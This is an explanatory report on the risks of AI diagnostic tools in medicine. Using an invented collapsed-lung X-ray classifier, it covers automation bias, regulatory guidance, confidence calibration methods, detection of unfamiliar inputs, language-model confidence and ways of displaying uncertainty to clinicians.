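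The comparison should also include false flags. Under the table's assumptions, doctors act on about 50 false flags for 4.2 prevented misses, or 12 for each. If doctors at both of the hospitals described earlier dismissed 2% of correct flags, those at the better-organized hospital would prevent 6.2 misses and act on 15 false flags, about 2 for each prevented miss. Those at the busier hospital would prevent 1.2 misses and act on 95 false flags, or 79 for each. These ratios are upper limits, because unaided doctors would have misread some of those healthy lungs anyway. Still, a device with a clear benefit at one hospital may be hard to justify at the other.

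### "The clinician reviews every result"

Manufacturers of advisory tools often cite the clinician's review as a safeguard, as a2z Radiology AI does for its CT software. The review does prevent harm. Under the assumptions above, it reduces the number of false clearances that affect patients from 10 to 4, and the number of false flags that do so from 495 to about 50.

The doctor's review is not independent of the device, because some images are difficult for both and because the doctor sees the device's output before deciding. A risk analysis that wrongly assumed independence would multiply a 10% miss rate for the device by a 10% miss rate for doctors and conclude that together they miss only 1% of collapses, or one patient in 100, whereas the assumed acceptance rate gives four in 100.

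The strength of doctors' review as a risk control also depends on what the manufacturer has built. A sentence in the manual telling doctors to review every image is information for safety, the lowest category of risk control. To count as a protective measure, the review needs a product feature that makes it happen and lets the doctor intervene. ISO recommends usability evaluation to verify that an intervention feature works during human oversight. The manufacturer therefore needs evidence that doctors can, and do, reject wrong outputs.

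A usable risk analysis entry for clinician review would state who reviews the image, what they have seen beforehand, how long they have, and what share of the device's errors they catch. It is not sufficient to list "the clinician reviews every result" as a control.

### Slips and mistaken beliefs

IEC 62366-1, the international usability standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to describe the intended users and settings, identify foreseeable use errors, and write scenarios in which those errors could cause harm. They must then design the interface to prevent the errors and evaluate it with users during development and at its end.

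This process works well for slips, in which a person intends the right action but does another, such as clicking on the wrong patient. An observer can see the slip, and the designer can move the button. But a doctor who accepts a false clearance does what she meant to do, so there is no slip to observe. If every output in a usability test is correct, a doctor who accepts everything without looking will get a perfect score.

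The standard defines a use error as an action, or a failure to act, whose result differs from what the manufacturer intended or the user expected. It excludes device malfunctions. But a false clearance may not be a malfunction, because a device with 90% sensitivity is expected to miss 10% of cases. The engineers may record the miss as normal performance, while the usability team sees a doctor following the device as designed. Unless someone writes a scenario in which the device misses a case and the doctor accepts the result, neither team will analyse that combination.

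That is a weakness more in how teams apply the standard than in its wording, which allows a scenario to include a wrong output. *Usability Engineering for Medical Devices using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technology* (2024), a position paper by specialists from companies including Siemens, Philips and Stryker, keeps the standard's process and adds AI-specific recommendations at each step. The FDA also warns of "distinct information comprehension risks" in its draft AI guidance, as quoted by Research Collective, a human factors consultancy.

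### The Mathias guide

Rebecca Mathias and colleagues argue in their 2026 *NEJM AI* guide that existing requirements only partly address many risks that come from how people use AI devices. According to TU Dresden, the team reviewed usability and safety standards, regulatory guidance and research, and consulted experts in clinical practice, regulation and human factors. They identified seven risks, which the table applies to the invented device.

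| Risk in the guide | How it could arise with the collapsed-lung tool |
|---|---|
| Misunderstood output | A doctor reads "90%" as the severity of the collapse |
| Miscalibrated trust | Doctors trust the device too much at one hospital and ignore it at another |
| Automation bias | A doctor accepts a missing flag without examining the lung edges |
| Loss of skill | After two years with the tool, doctors find fewer small collapses by themselves |
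| Stress from technology | A doctor facing constant flags hurries through the images |
| Use beyond the intended purpose | Staff start using the tool on children, though its maker tested it only on adults |
| Errors after system changes or between modes | The hospital raises the flag threshold and the night shift does not know |

Miscalibrated trust and automation bias overlap, so a team that lists them separately could count the same harm twice. The guide is more useful as a prompt for risks that a task-by-task analysis tends to overlook. Loss of skill, for example, develops over months, so a list of what a doctor does with one X-ray will not include it. It would still change the analysis, because doctors who find fewer collapses by themselves will probably accept more false clearances.

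The guide also makes seven recommendations. Manufacturers should define who will use the device, in what setting, and which tasks belong to the person and which to the system. They should present results clearly, fit them into existing workflows, train users where necessary and provide a safe fallback in case the system fails. After launch, they should watch for misuse and over-reliance, correct them, and tell users about changes so that they can adapt their work.

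Most of these measures are sensible for any medical software, and the guide states them in general terms so they fit many products. Mathias and colleagues plan to test them in pilot projects. A manufacturer can use the guide to find entries missing from its risk analysis, but following the guide does not show that a device is safe.

### What regulators ask

**The FDA's draft on AI-enabled devices.** The FDA's January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, contains the most detailed American recommendations. The agency still marked it as a draft in July 2026, and *Common Q&A from Emergo's Human Factors webinar on FDA's 2025 AI Draft* (Davis, Forton and Henry, 2026) also describes it as one. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts the final version on the agency's B-list, which has lower priority than its A-list. A separate guidance on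 what human factors information to submit is on the same list. Even the final version would contain only non-binding recommendations.

In the draft, the FDA recommends that manufacturers submit a risk management file and describe how the device fits into clinical work, including how much it automates compared with current care. They should also explain how settings that users can change, such as alert thresholds and heatmaps, might affect decisions. If the interface serves as a risk control, the manufacturer should describe it and separately analyse whether it works, because a screenshot of a warning doesn't show whether users heed it.

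The draft also recommends that manufacturers use labelling to explain what the output means, state known limitations and report performance with confidence intervals. The FDA's examples of performance measures include positive predictive value, the share of flags that are right. For the invented device, this is 15%.

The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which programs fall outside device regulation. The current version, from 29 January, replaced one issued on 6 January. To be exempt, software must meet four criteria, one of which is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation and do not rely mainly on the recommendation. The collapsed-lung tool cannot qualify, because software that analyses medical images remains a device however clearly it shows the basis for its recommendations.

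The FDA's reasoning is still relevant to a tool for emergency departments. The agency argues that urgency increases automation bias by leaving too little time to consider other information, so it does not treat software for critical, time-sensitive decisions as open to independent review. This test decides whether software is exempt from regulation and does not set rules for controls in regulated devices. But a manufacturer whose main safeguard is a hurried doctor's review should expect the agency to question that safeguard.

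The FDA cites little evidence for its concern. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the 6 January version of the guidance, objects that the FDA relies on a single aeronautics paper from 2004, even though physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work. The 29 January version still cites only that paper. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), also from a law firm, adds that the FDA has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

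Newer research would have better supported the FDA's general concern, since experiments by Dratsch and others found that clinicians do follow wrong outputs. The claim about urgency has weaker support. In Rosbach and colleagues' pathology experiment, a countdown made experts rely more on the model's estimate but did not increase the number of harmful switches.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, since explaining the bias to the students in Skitka's study did not reduce their omission errors.

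These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including medical devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale.

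In June 2026, ISO published ISO/TS 24971-2, its guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning (ISO, 2026). It does not cover devices that use large language models or other generative AI, so the maker of a tool that drafts radiology reports cannot rely on it. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) notes that the guidance builds on a 2023 document from AAMI, an American standards body, and adds no requirements to ISO 14971. The FDA's earlier draft guidance recommends a related AAMI document, CR34971, for the risk assessment, according to Faegre Drinker's *FDA makes draft guidance available on lifecycle management and marketing submission recommendations*.

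The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) is also developing shared guidance. Its April 2026 draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*, treats human oversight as a concern throughout a device's life, alongside quality management, risk management and cybersecurity.

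## Making the confidence score true

The risk analysis for the collapsed-lung tool relied on the displayed percentage matching how often flags are right. Most flags currently show 90%, but only about 15% are right. The development team has to find out why the percentage is wrong before correcting it, because each standard correction fixes a different fault.

### Why a raw score is not a probability

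An image classifier combines what it detects in an image into one number, the logit, which can be positive or negative and of any size. A fixed formula then converts the logit into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−logit))

The logistic function converts a logit of 0 to 50% and a logit of 2.2 to 90%. It makes every result look like a percentage, but it does not ensure that nine in ten patients who score 90% have the disease.

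Training pushes scores towards the observed frequencies, but only for the training images. Once a large network classifies nearly all of those correctly, further training mostly moves the scores closer to 0% and 100%. New images are harder, so their scores are too extreme. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) described this pattern, in which calibration got worse even as classification errors fell.

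The score also depends on how common the disease was in the training images. Developers often collect equal numbers of images with and without the disease so that the model has enough examples to learn from. A score of 90% can be right for that collection but far too high in an emergency department, where the disease is less common.

A score is calibrated if, for every value r that the device can produce,

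P(disease | score = r) = r

If the score is calibrated, 90% of patients who score 90% have the disease. "Confidence" can also mean the chance that the device's answer is right. In that sense, a 5% score for a collapsed lung is 95% confidence that the lung is intact, so the team must decide which of the two numbers a display shows.

### Checking the score against what happened

A reliability table compares scores with outcomes. The team usually groups the scores into bands and takes the average score in each. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the invented device rounds every score to one of five values. It scores all 10,000 X-rays, but doctors see the score only when the device flags an X-ray.

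| Score | Images | Collapses predicted | Collapses observed | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7,924 | 396 | 4 | 0.05% |
| 20% | 1,191 | 238 | 3 | 0.25% |
| 50% | 300 | 150 | 3 | 1% |
| 90% (flagged) | 480 | 432 | 40 | 8.3% |
| 99% (flagged) | 105 | 104 | 50 | 48% |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,320 | 100 | 1% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the predicted and observed rates, weighted by the number of images in each band:

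ECE = sum over bands of (share of images × |observed rate − average score|)

The device's five bands contribute 3.9, 2.4, 1.5, 3.9 and 0.5 percentage points, so the ECE is about 12 points, or 0.12. That average greatly understates the error in the figures that doctors see. The average gap among the 585 flagged images is 76 points, but the unflagged images outnumber them 16 to 1 and have much smaller gaps, which lowers the overall average.

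The measured error also depends on how the scores are divided into bands. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) point out that if most scores lie near 100%, most bands of equal width will be almost empty. They prefer bands that hold equal numbers of cases. For the collapsed-lung tool, such bands would obscure the error on flagged images, because the top fifth of the images would mix 585 flags with 1,415 unflagged X-rays. A team checking a tool for a rare disease should calculate the error separately for flagged images.

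ECE also does not measure whether the scores are useful. If 1% of patients have the disease, a program that gave every patient a score of 1% would have an ECE of zero but could not distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. That ability is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The invented device has an AUROC of 0.96, despite its badly inflated percentages. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, explain that the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every probability from a cancer model by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, even though no patient would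 then seem to need major surgery.

The Brier score combines both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, counting disease as 1 and no disease as 0, so lower is better:

Brier score = average of (score − outcome)²

The device's Brier score is 0.056. Giving every patient a score of 1% would yield 0.0099, and replacing each of the device's scores with the observed rate would yield 0.0073. The last two numbers are close, although only the device's corrected scores can help identify a collapsed lung. The range of the Brier score changes with how common the outcome is, according to *A Personalized Predictive Model that Jointly Optimizes Discrimination and Calibration* (2024), so a team cannot judge the number without knowing the prevalence.

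The calibration intercept and slope show what kind of error the scores contain. The team fits a line to the log-odds, where odds are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease:

log-odds of disease = intercept + slope × log-odds of the score

Perfectly calibrated scores have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A negative intercept, which statisticians usually estimate with the slope held at 1, means the scores are too high overall. A slope below 1 means they are too extreme, with high scores too high and low scores too low. The invented device has a slope of about 1 and an intercept of about −4.6, so its odds are roughly 99 times too high at every score. That points to a difference in prevalence, because a model whose only fault was extreme scores would have a slope below 1.

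| Measure | Invented device | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.12 | Large errors in small bands; whether the scores separate sick from healthy |
| Brier score | 0.056 | Whether a poor result comes from calibration or from ranking |
| Intercept | −4.6 | Errors in opposite directions that cancel out |
| Slope | About 1 | Errors that do not follow a straight line, such as scores that are wrong only in the middle |
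| AUROC | 0.96 | Calibration |

Because each number can mislead, Van Calster and colleagues recommend always reporting a calibration plot, which is the reliability table drawn as a graph.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects scores that are too extreme or too cautious. It divides every logit by one number, the temperature T, before converting it to a score:

corrected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−logit/T))

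A temperature above 1 moves scores towards 50%, a temperature below 1 moves them towards 0% or 100%, and a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. If an early version of the collapsed-lung tool were overconfident even on the developers' own half-and-half collection, the team would correct it as follows.

1. Finish training the model and freeze it.
2. Run it on a separate calibration set. Suppose that 200 images there score 95%, which is a logit of 2.94, and that 162 of them (81%) show a collapsed lung.
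3. Try different temperatures. At T = 2, the logit becomes 1.47 and the score becomes 81%.
4. Keep the temperature with the lowest average penalty. The usual penalty for an image is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the score gave to the true outcome. A confident error therefore costs far more than a hesitant one.
5. Apply that temperature to every future image, and check the result on a final test set.

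| Temperature | A score of 95% becomes | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.61 |
| 2 | 81% | 0.49 |
| 3 | 73% | 0.50 |

A real calculation would use every image in the calibration set, not only those that scored 95%.

*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) cites an earlier study of cervical cell samples by the same team, in which temperature scaling cut ECE by 85 to 95% for every model tested. But *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) compared image models on four biomedical datasets and concluded that sophisticated calibration methods developed on everyday photographs may not carry over to medical images.

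Temperature scaling also leaves the order of the scores unchanged. If a false flag scores higher than a true one, it still will afterwards.

### Why calibration needs its own data

The team cannot use the training images to choose the temperature. The model has already learned to classify those images almost perfectly, so its extreme scores look justified on them and the temperature comes out too low. The team also cannot use the final test images, because it would then be measuring calibration on the same images it had used to improve calibration.

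Calibrating a confidence score requires separate images for training, calibration and final testing, with all of a patient's X-rays in the same set. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) used half of their images for training, a tenth for calibration and other development choices, and the rest for two separate tests.

In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two models on chest X-rays from one American dataset, CheXpert, and tested them on another, MIMIC-CXR. They used the same 202 CheXpert images to select the best version of each model, set its temperature and measure its performance on CheXpert. The temperatures were all below 1, so the correction made the models more confident. On MIMIC-CXR, this raised one model's average confidence in its wrong answers about collapsed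 lungs from 83.3% to 86.4%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.022 to 0.028.

Zhang and colleagues stress that confidence in wrong answers rose for both models and both diseases they studied. A temperature below 1 necessarily has this effect, because it raises confidence in every answer, right or wrong. The more informative result is that the extra confidence did not clearly improve calibration at the new site, so a temperature that suits one hospital's images may not suit another's.

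### Correcting for prevalence

Temperature scaling cannot correct the invented device's score of 50%, which should be 1%. A score of 50% has a logit of 0, and 0 divided by any temperature is still 0, so the score stays at 50%. The device needs a correction for prevalence instead.

Suppose the score was accurate in the developers' collection, where half the images showed a collapsed lung. Of every 100 images that scored 90%, 90 showed a collapse and 10 did not, so the odds of a collapse were 9 to 1. Because the collection had as many images with a collapse as without, these odds came entirely from the image. A score of 90% was nine times as common among images with a collapse as among those without.

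In the emergency department, 1% of patients have a collapsed lung, so the odds before anyone looks at the image are 1 to 99. Multiplying by nine gives odds of 9 to 99, which is a probability of 9 ÷ (9 + 99), or about 8%. In the reliability table, 40 of the 480 images marked 90% show a collapsed lung, which is also about 8%.

The general correction is

corrected odds = odds of the score × (local prevalence odds ÷ original prevalence odds)

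The original prevalence is that of the images on which the team last calibrated the score. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, give the equivalent formula for probabilities. With score r, original prevalence p and local prevalence q, it is

corrected score = r(q/p) ÷ [r(q/p) + (1 − r)(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

For the invented device, this is 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.198), or 8.3% again. The same "90%" means something different in each setting.

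| Local prevalence | What a score of 90% should be |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 1% |

The uncorrected figure encourages a doctor to accept a false flag because it implies odds of nine to one that the flag is right. If she sees a faint line that might be a fold of skin, "90%" gives her a reason to call it a collapsed lung, when the odds are actually eleven to one that the lung is intact. How doctors would read the corrected figure, "8%", is a separate question of display.

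The team must convert the flag threshold along with the score. If the device originally flagged everything above 70%, the equivalent threshold after correction is 2.3%. If the team left the threshold at 70%, the device would flag nothing, because the correction lowers even a score of 99% to 50%.

Godau and colleagues tested prevalence correction on 30 medical image tasks. Calibration error grew as the test prevalence moved away from the development prevalence, and temperature scaling alone did not prevent this. The error stayed close to zero when they added a constant to the rescaled logits and weighted the calibration images to match the expected prevalence. This method needs an estimate of local prevalence but no newly labelled images. However, their most unbalanced tests had one class ten times as common as another, a much smaller shift than the move from 50% to 1%. They also found that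 only one of 53 papers using the same datasets explicitly mentioned recalibration.

The correction assumes that the disease looks the same in both places. If the developers' collection contained mostly large collapses and the emergency department sees mostly small ones, the factor of nine is wrong too. The team still has to check the corrected scores against local outcomes.

### Good on average, wrong for a group

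A corrected score can match the overall rate and still be wrong for particular patients. Suppose the 480 flags now show 8%, and half come from a fixed X-ray machine, half from a portable one used for patients too ill to stand.

| Machine | Flags showing 8% | Collapsed lungs | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 240 | 4 | 1.7% |
| Portable | 240 | 36 | 15% |
| Both | 480 | 40 | 8.3% |

For the sicker patients, the figure is only about half of what it should be, even though the combined row looks almost perfect. Hospitals can differ in the same way, so a single correction for all of a manufacturer's customers would be wrong for many of them.

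Kina and Petersen studied this problem with chest drains, the tubes inserted to treat a collapsed lung. Models can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapse. The researchers built training sets in which 75% of patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and 75% of the others did not. On test images where drains and collapses were unrelated, the model was overconfident when a drain was present and underconfident when it was absent.

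The underconfidence matters more in an emergency department, because a patient arriving with an untreated collapsed lung has no drain. Testing on images like those in the training set would not reveal the problem, since drains do predict collapsed lungs there. Kina and Petersen made the link artificially strong and tested on only 100 images, so the size of the effect may not apply to a real hospital. But reliance on drains also appears in ordinary data. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), all but one of the models detected collapsed lungs better when a drain was visible.

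Recalibrating the scores separately for images with and without drains helped. For one model, AUROC on the images that contradicted the learned pattern rose from 0.23 to 0.73. On images that fitted the pattern, it fell from nearly 1 to 0.73, because the drain no longer served as a clue to the answer. The method works only if the software can tell whether each new image contains a drain.

Checking calibration by group requires enough patients with the disease in each group. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, trained simple classifiers on top of an existing chest X-ray model. On one dataset, the AUROC for collapsed lung was a respectable 0.839, but the scores were overconfident. On a Spanish dataset, calibration looked worst for images from one scanner manufacturer, but that group contained only four collapsed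 lungs, so the result is weak evidence about the scanner.

The invented device would have the same difficulty. Among 60 flags showing 8%, the team should expect about 5 collapsed lungs, but anything from 1 (1.7%) to 10 (17%) would be unsurprising. The team therefore could not reliably distinguish the fixed machine from the portable one using 60 flags.

A team may not think to check the groups that matter. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) examined a model for enlarged hearts. Prevalence ranged from 10% to 24% across groups based on recorded information, such as patient demographics and how staff took the X-ray, but from 8% to 61% across groups that an algorithm found from the model's internal features. A single correction is most likely to fail where prevalence differs, although the difference does not prove that the scores are wrong.

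### Poor images and unfamiliar cases

A device's prediction can be uncertain because the image is poor or because the case is unlike anything in its training data. Statisticians call the first kind aleatoric uncertainty. In a blurred X-ray, for example, the edge of the lung may not be visible, and a second X-ray might show it but more training would not. The second kind is epistemic uncertainty, which better training data can reduce. An X-ray of a patient who has had a lung removed may be sharp but unlike the images the model was trained on. Another X-ray would not help, so the patient needs a doctor's own reading.

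A doctor cannot tell from a single percentage which problem she faces. The percentage may also be high for an image unlike those the classifier was trained on. The formula that produces the score always returns a number, and a classifier trained only to decide whether a lung has collapsed cannot report that the image does not show a chest. Pedersen and colleagues found one such image in the Spanish dataset, an X-ray of a skull labelled with lung diseases.

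In *PolypSAM-Open*, Hasan, Shahriar and colleagues (2026) measured this failure in colonoscopy. They took MedSAM, a general model for outlining structures in medical images, and adapted it to polyps with a standard method that adjusts only a small part of the model. They then tested it on 590 images of surgical instruments, such as wire snares and biopsy forceps, which had not appeared in the polyp training.

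In this test, the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen instrument image receives a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen polyp image. The AUROC was 0.5357 before fine-tuning and 0.4263 for the standard fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model therefore rated the instrument as more familiar than the polyp about 57% of the time, which is worse than chance. In some examples, it outlined instruments as if they were polyps. An endoscopist would see a neat outline with nothing to suggest that the software was working outside its training.

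Hasan and colleagues then trained a version that also measures how far an image's internal representation lies from that of a typical polyp. This distance measure recognized instruments with an AUROC of 0.9535, and the model's accuracy in outlining polyps barely changed. On the same model, a standard confidence score reached only 0.5074, barely better than chance, because the software outlines the sharp edges of instruments with high confidence. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of polyp images as unfamiliar, the distance measure still missed 21% of the instruments.

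The experiment used still images without testing blood, smoke or blur, so its results don't cover uncertainty caused by a poor image. It also included no endoscopists, so it did not test whether a warning would change what they do. But it shows that a team needs a separate check for unfamiliar inputs, because neither a temperature nor a prevalence correction calculated from polyp images can make the score meaningful for a snare. The team would still have to decide whether the device should withhold its output for such inputs.

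### Confidence that language models state

Tools that write their findings in prose can also state a confidence. An image classifier calculates a probability for each prediction, but a language model generates "90%" as part of its text. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* notes that such a model may present an answer confidently even when its underlying probabilities are very uncertain. The stated confidence is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are correct.

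The best results on exam questions are fairly good. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six models 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions each, 100 from each of 20 specialties.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
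| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 ranked second for accuracy but fifth for calibration. Across specialties, the average error ranged from 0.041 for skin disease to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Each specialty had only 100 questions, so chance accounts for part of every gap, but a threefold difference is a good reason not to rely on one overall figure.

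Newer models have since replaced most of these, but a team cannot assume that an upgrade improves calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 general questions and found that newer models were not always better calibrated, and that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

A model that is well calibrated on ordinary questions can also lose that calibration when none of the available answers is right. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 exam questions. GPT-5 answered 82.8% correctly, with an average stated confidence of 80.9%. The researchers then replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose that option only 19.2% of the time, yet its average confidence was still 69.1%. GPT-4o chose it 38.2% of the time, but gave a wrong answer with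 high confidence in 42.8% of cases, compared with 18.6% for GPT-5.

The test is somewhat artificial because the clinical details were unchanged, so a model could reasonably treat the task as choosing the best remaining option. Still, a real patient may have a condition the software has not considered, and a high stated confidence would then mislead the doctor. When the original questions carried a warning that details might be missing, the models' confidence barely changed.

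Results on medical images are worse. Byun and colleagues tested eight open models on questions about scans and X-rays. Accuracy ranged from 43% to 65%, and average confidence, measured by how consistently a model repeated its answer, was 19 to 34 points higher. Larger models were no better calibrated, and rewording the request did not consistently help. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* found almost no correlation between accuracy and the certainty models stated when explaining radiology results to patients. The models presented 88.4% of the most serious errors with high confidence.

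A team may do better with the probabilities that a language model assigns to its words than with the confidence it states, if the supplier makes those probabilities available. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared the two on 2,487 exam questions. The word probabilities had the better Brier score for every model, but GPT-4o's score improved only from 0.10 to 0.09. Smaller models were poorly calibrated on both measures.

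A correction calculated from separate data also helps. Byun and colleagues used Platt scaling, which adjusts the slope and intercept of the log-odds. On questions with a fixed set of answers, it reduced the average ECE of stated confidence in the mid-sized models from 0.243 to 0.038. But it left the order of the scores unchanged, and the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was only 0.52 to 0.60. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) reports that the stated confidence of two small models similarly could not meaningfully separate right from wrong answers on questions that needed several steps of clinical reasoning.

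The maker of a report-drafting tool could therefore achieve a low calibration error and still have nothing useful to display. If a model is right 60% of the time and its confidence scores are barely lower when it is wrong, calibrating the scores will put a figure close to 60% beside almost every report. The doctor would learn how reliable the tool is on average, but not whether to doubt the report in front of her.

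## Choosing how to show uncertainty

Once the development team corrects the invented tool's score for prevalence, the tool shows "8%" for an X-ray that used to get "90%". The new figure is right on average, but a doctor might wrongly conclude from it that the patient is almost certainly fine and move on. The team therefore also has to choose how to present the score.

### One X-ray, eight displays

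The table shows eight ways to display the result for one of the 480 X-rays with this score. Forty of the 480 showed a collapsed lung.

| Format | On the screen | What the doctor may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Bare label | "Collapsed lung suspected" | The lung has probably collapsed |
| Percentage | "8%" | The patient is safe, or 8% of the lung has collapsed |
| Risk band | "High risk" | A collapse is more likely than not |
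| Score with observed rate | "Score 90: 8 of 100 such X-rays showed a collapsed lung" | The rate is the same for every patient and hospital |
| Interval | "8% (6% to 11%)" | This patient's own risk must lie in that range |
| Set of diagnoses | "Collapsed lung or skin fold" | Nothing else is possible, or the two are equally likely |
| Highlighted region | A box around the top of the left lung | The rest of the image is clear |
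| Worded doubt | "Possible collapsed lung" | Whatever "possible" means to her |

The bare label gives the doctor the least information, so she has to guess how likely a flag is to be right. The same words would appear on these 480 flags, of which 8% are right, and on the 105 flags with the highest score, of which 48% are right.

The percentage is risky because it looks small. If doctors dismissed every flag marked "8%", they would miss 40 of the 100 collapsed lungs. Yet 8% is eight times the rate among all patients and almost 80 times the rate among unflagged X-rays. That risk justifies a second look at the edge of the lung, but not a chest drain. Doctors can judge this more easily if the screen also shows the rate among all patients.

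An observed rate comes from real cases, but it still describes a group of patients. In the earlier example of two X-ray machines, 15% of these flags were right on the portable machine and fewer than 2% on the fixed one, so the display should state which patients the rate comes from.

The interval of 6% to 11% shows only how precisely the team can estimate the rate from 480 images. With 4,800 images, it would shrink to about 7.6% to 9.1%, but the doctor would know no more about whether this patient's lung has collapsed. Intervals are more useful for measurements. If a tool estimates the gap between the lung and the chest wall at 12 to 20 millimetres, she can see whether that range includes the size at which she would treat.

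A highlighted region shows the clinician where to look but not how likely the finding is. A written caveat is of little use if it is the same for every flag. It helps more when it gives a reason the clinician can check, such as "the shoulder blade overlaps the edge of the lung".

Some tools hide the probability but let the user change the threshold. ADIS, the autism software that Leroy and colleagues tested, has a slider that sets the minimum confidence at which the model labels a behaviour. Moving the slider can change the suggested diagnosis, so two clinicians using different settings could get opposite suggestions from the same record. Because the screen shows no probabilities, they wouldn't learn how close the decision was.

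### Sets of diagnoses with a known error rate

A set of possible diagnoses is useful only if the team knows how often such sets contain the right one. Conformal prediction is a method for building sets with a chosen error rate. For example, a later version of the invented tool might offer three explanations for a thin line near the edge of the lung: a collapsed lung, a skin fold or a bulla (an air pocket inside the lung).

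1. The team decides how often the set may leave out the right diagnosis, here 10% of the time.
2. It runs the finished model on new images whose diagnosis it already knows. This example uses 19, though a real team would use hundreds.
3. It gives each image an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. If the model gave the true diagnosis 95%, the error score is 0.05.
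4. It sorts the error scores from lowest to highest and finds the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − error rate), rounded up, where n is the number of images. Here that is 20 × 0.9, or the 18th. Suppose the 18th score is 0.75.
5. For each new patient, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − 0.75, or 25%.

| New image | Collapsed lung | Skin fold | Bulla | Set on the screen |
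|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 7% | 3% | Collapsed lung |
| B | 52% | 41% | 7% | Collapsed lung or skin fold |
| C | 36% | 33% | 31% | All three |

The method works because of a simple argument about ranking. If a new image comes from the same source as the 19, its error score is equally likely to land in any of the 20 positions when the team sorts all 20 together. In 18 of those positions, the score is no higher than the threshold, so the set contains the right diagnosis. Therefore

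P(the set contains the true diagnosis) ≥ 1 − error rate

This coverage guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, although a poor model will produce long, unhelpful sets.

The guarantee is an average over similar cases and does not apply to each patient. Suppose the tool produces 100 sets of possible diagnoses. Sixty contain a single diagnosis, and 50 of those are right. The other 40 contain two or three diagnoses and always include the right one. Coverage is 90%, as guaranteed, but only 83% of the single diagnoses are right. A doctor who saw a single diagnosis with a "90%" guarantee would trust it too much.

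Rare diseases create a bigger problem, because a tool that always answered "no collapsed lung" would meet the 90% guarantee without finding a single collapse. The team can prevent this by calculating a separate threshold for each diagnosis from images with that diagnosis. The 90% guarantee then applies to patients with a collapsed lung as a group. The team needs at least 9 confirmed collapses for a 90% guarantee and 99 for a 99% guarantee. Separate thresholds also put "collapsed lung" into more healthy patients' prediction sets.

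The guarantee is also an average over the sets of calibration images that the team might have collected. With only 19 images, a particular tool's long-run coverage could easily fall between 74% and 99%. With 1,000, it would usually be between 88% and 92%. If the tool moves to a hospital with different patients or machines, the ranking argument no longer holds and the team needs new calibration images.

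For a tool that only decides whether a lung has collapsed, the largest possible set is "collapsed lung or no collapsed lung". That set gives the doctor no answer, so the team might as well withhold the output.

### Trust and accuracy

Tschandl and colleagues compared several ways of displaying AI output in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020). Participants chose among seven diagnoses for images of skin lesions. Seeing a probability for each diagnosis improved their accuracy, but seeing a single probability of cancer or a selection of similar images did not. The result makes sense because the probability of cancer does not help anyone choose between two harmless lesions. Wrong AI output misled participants at every level of experience, so even the most helpful format did not protect them from a faulty model.

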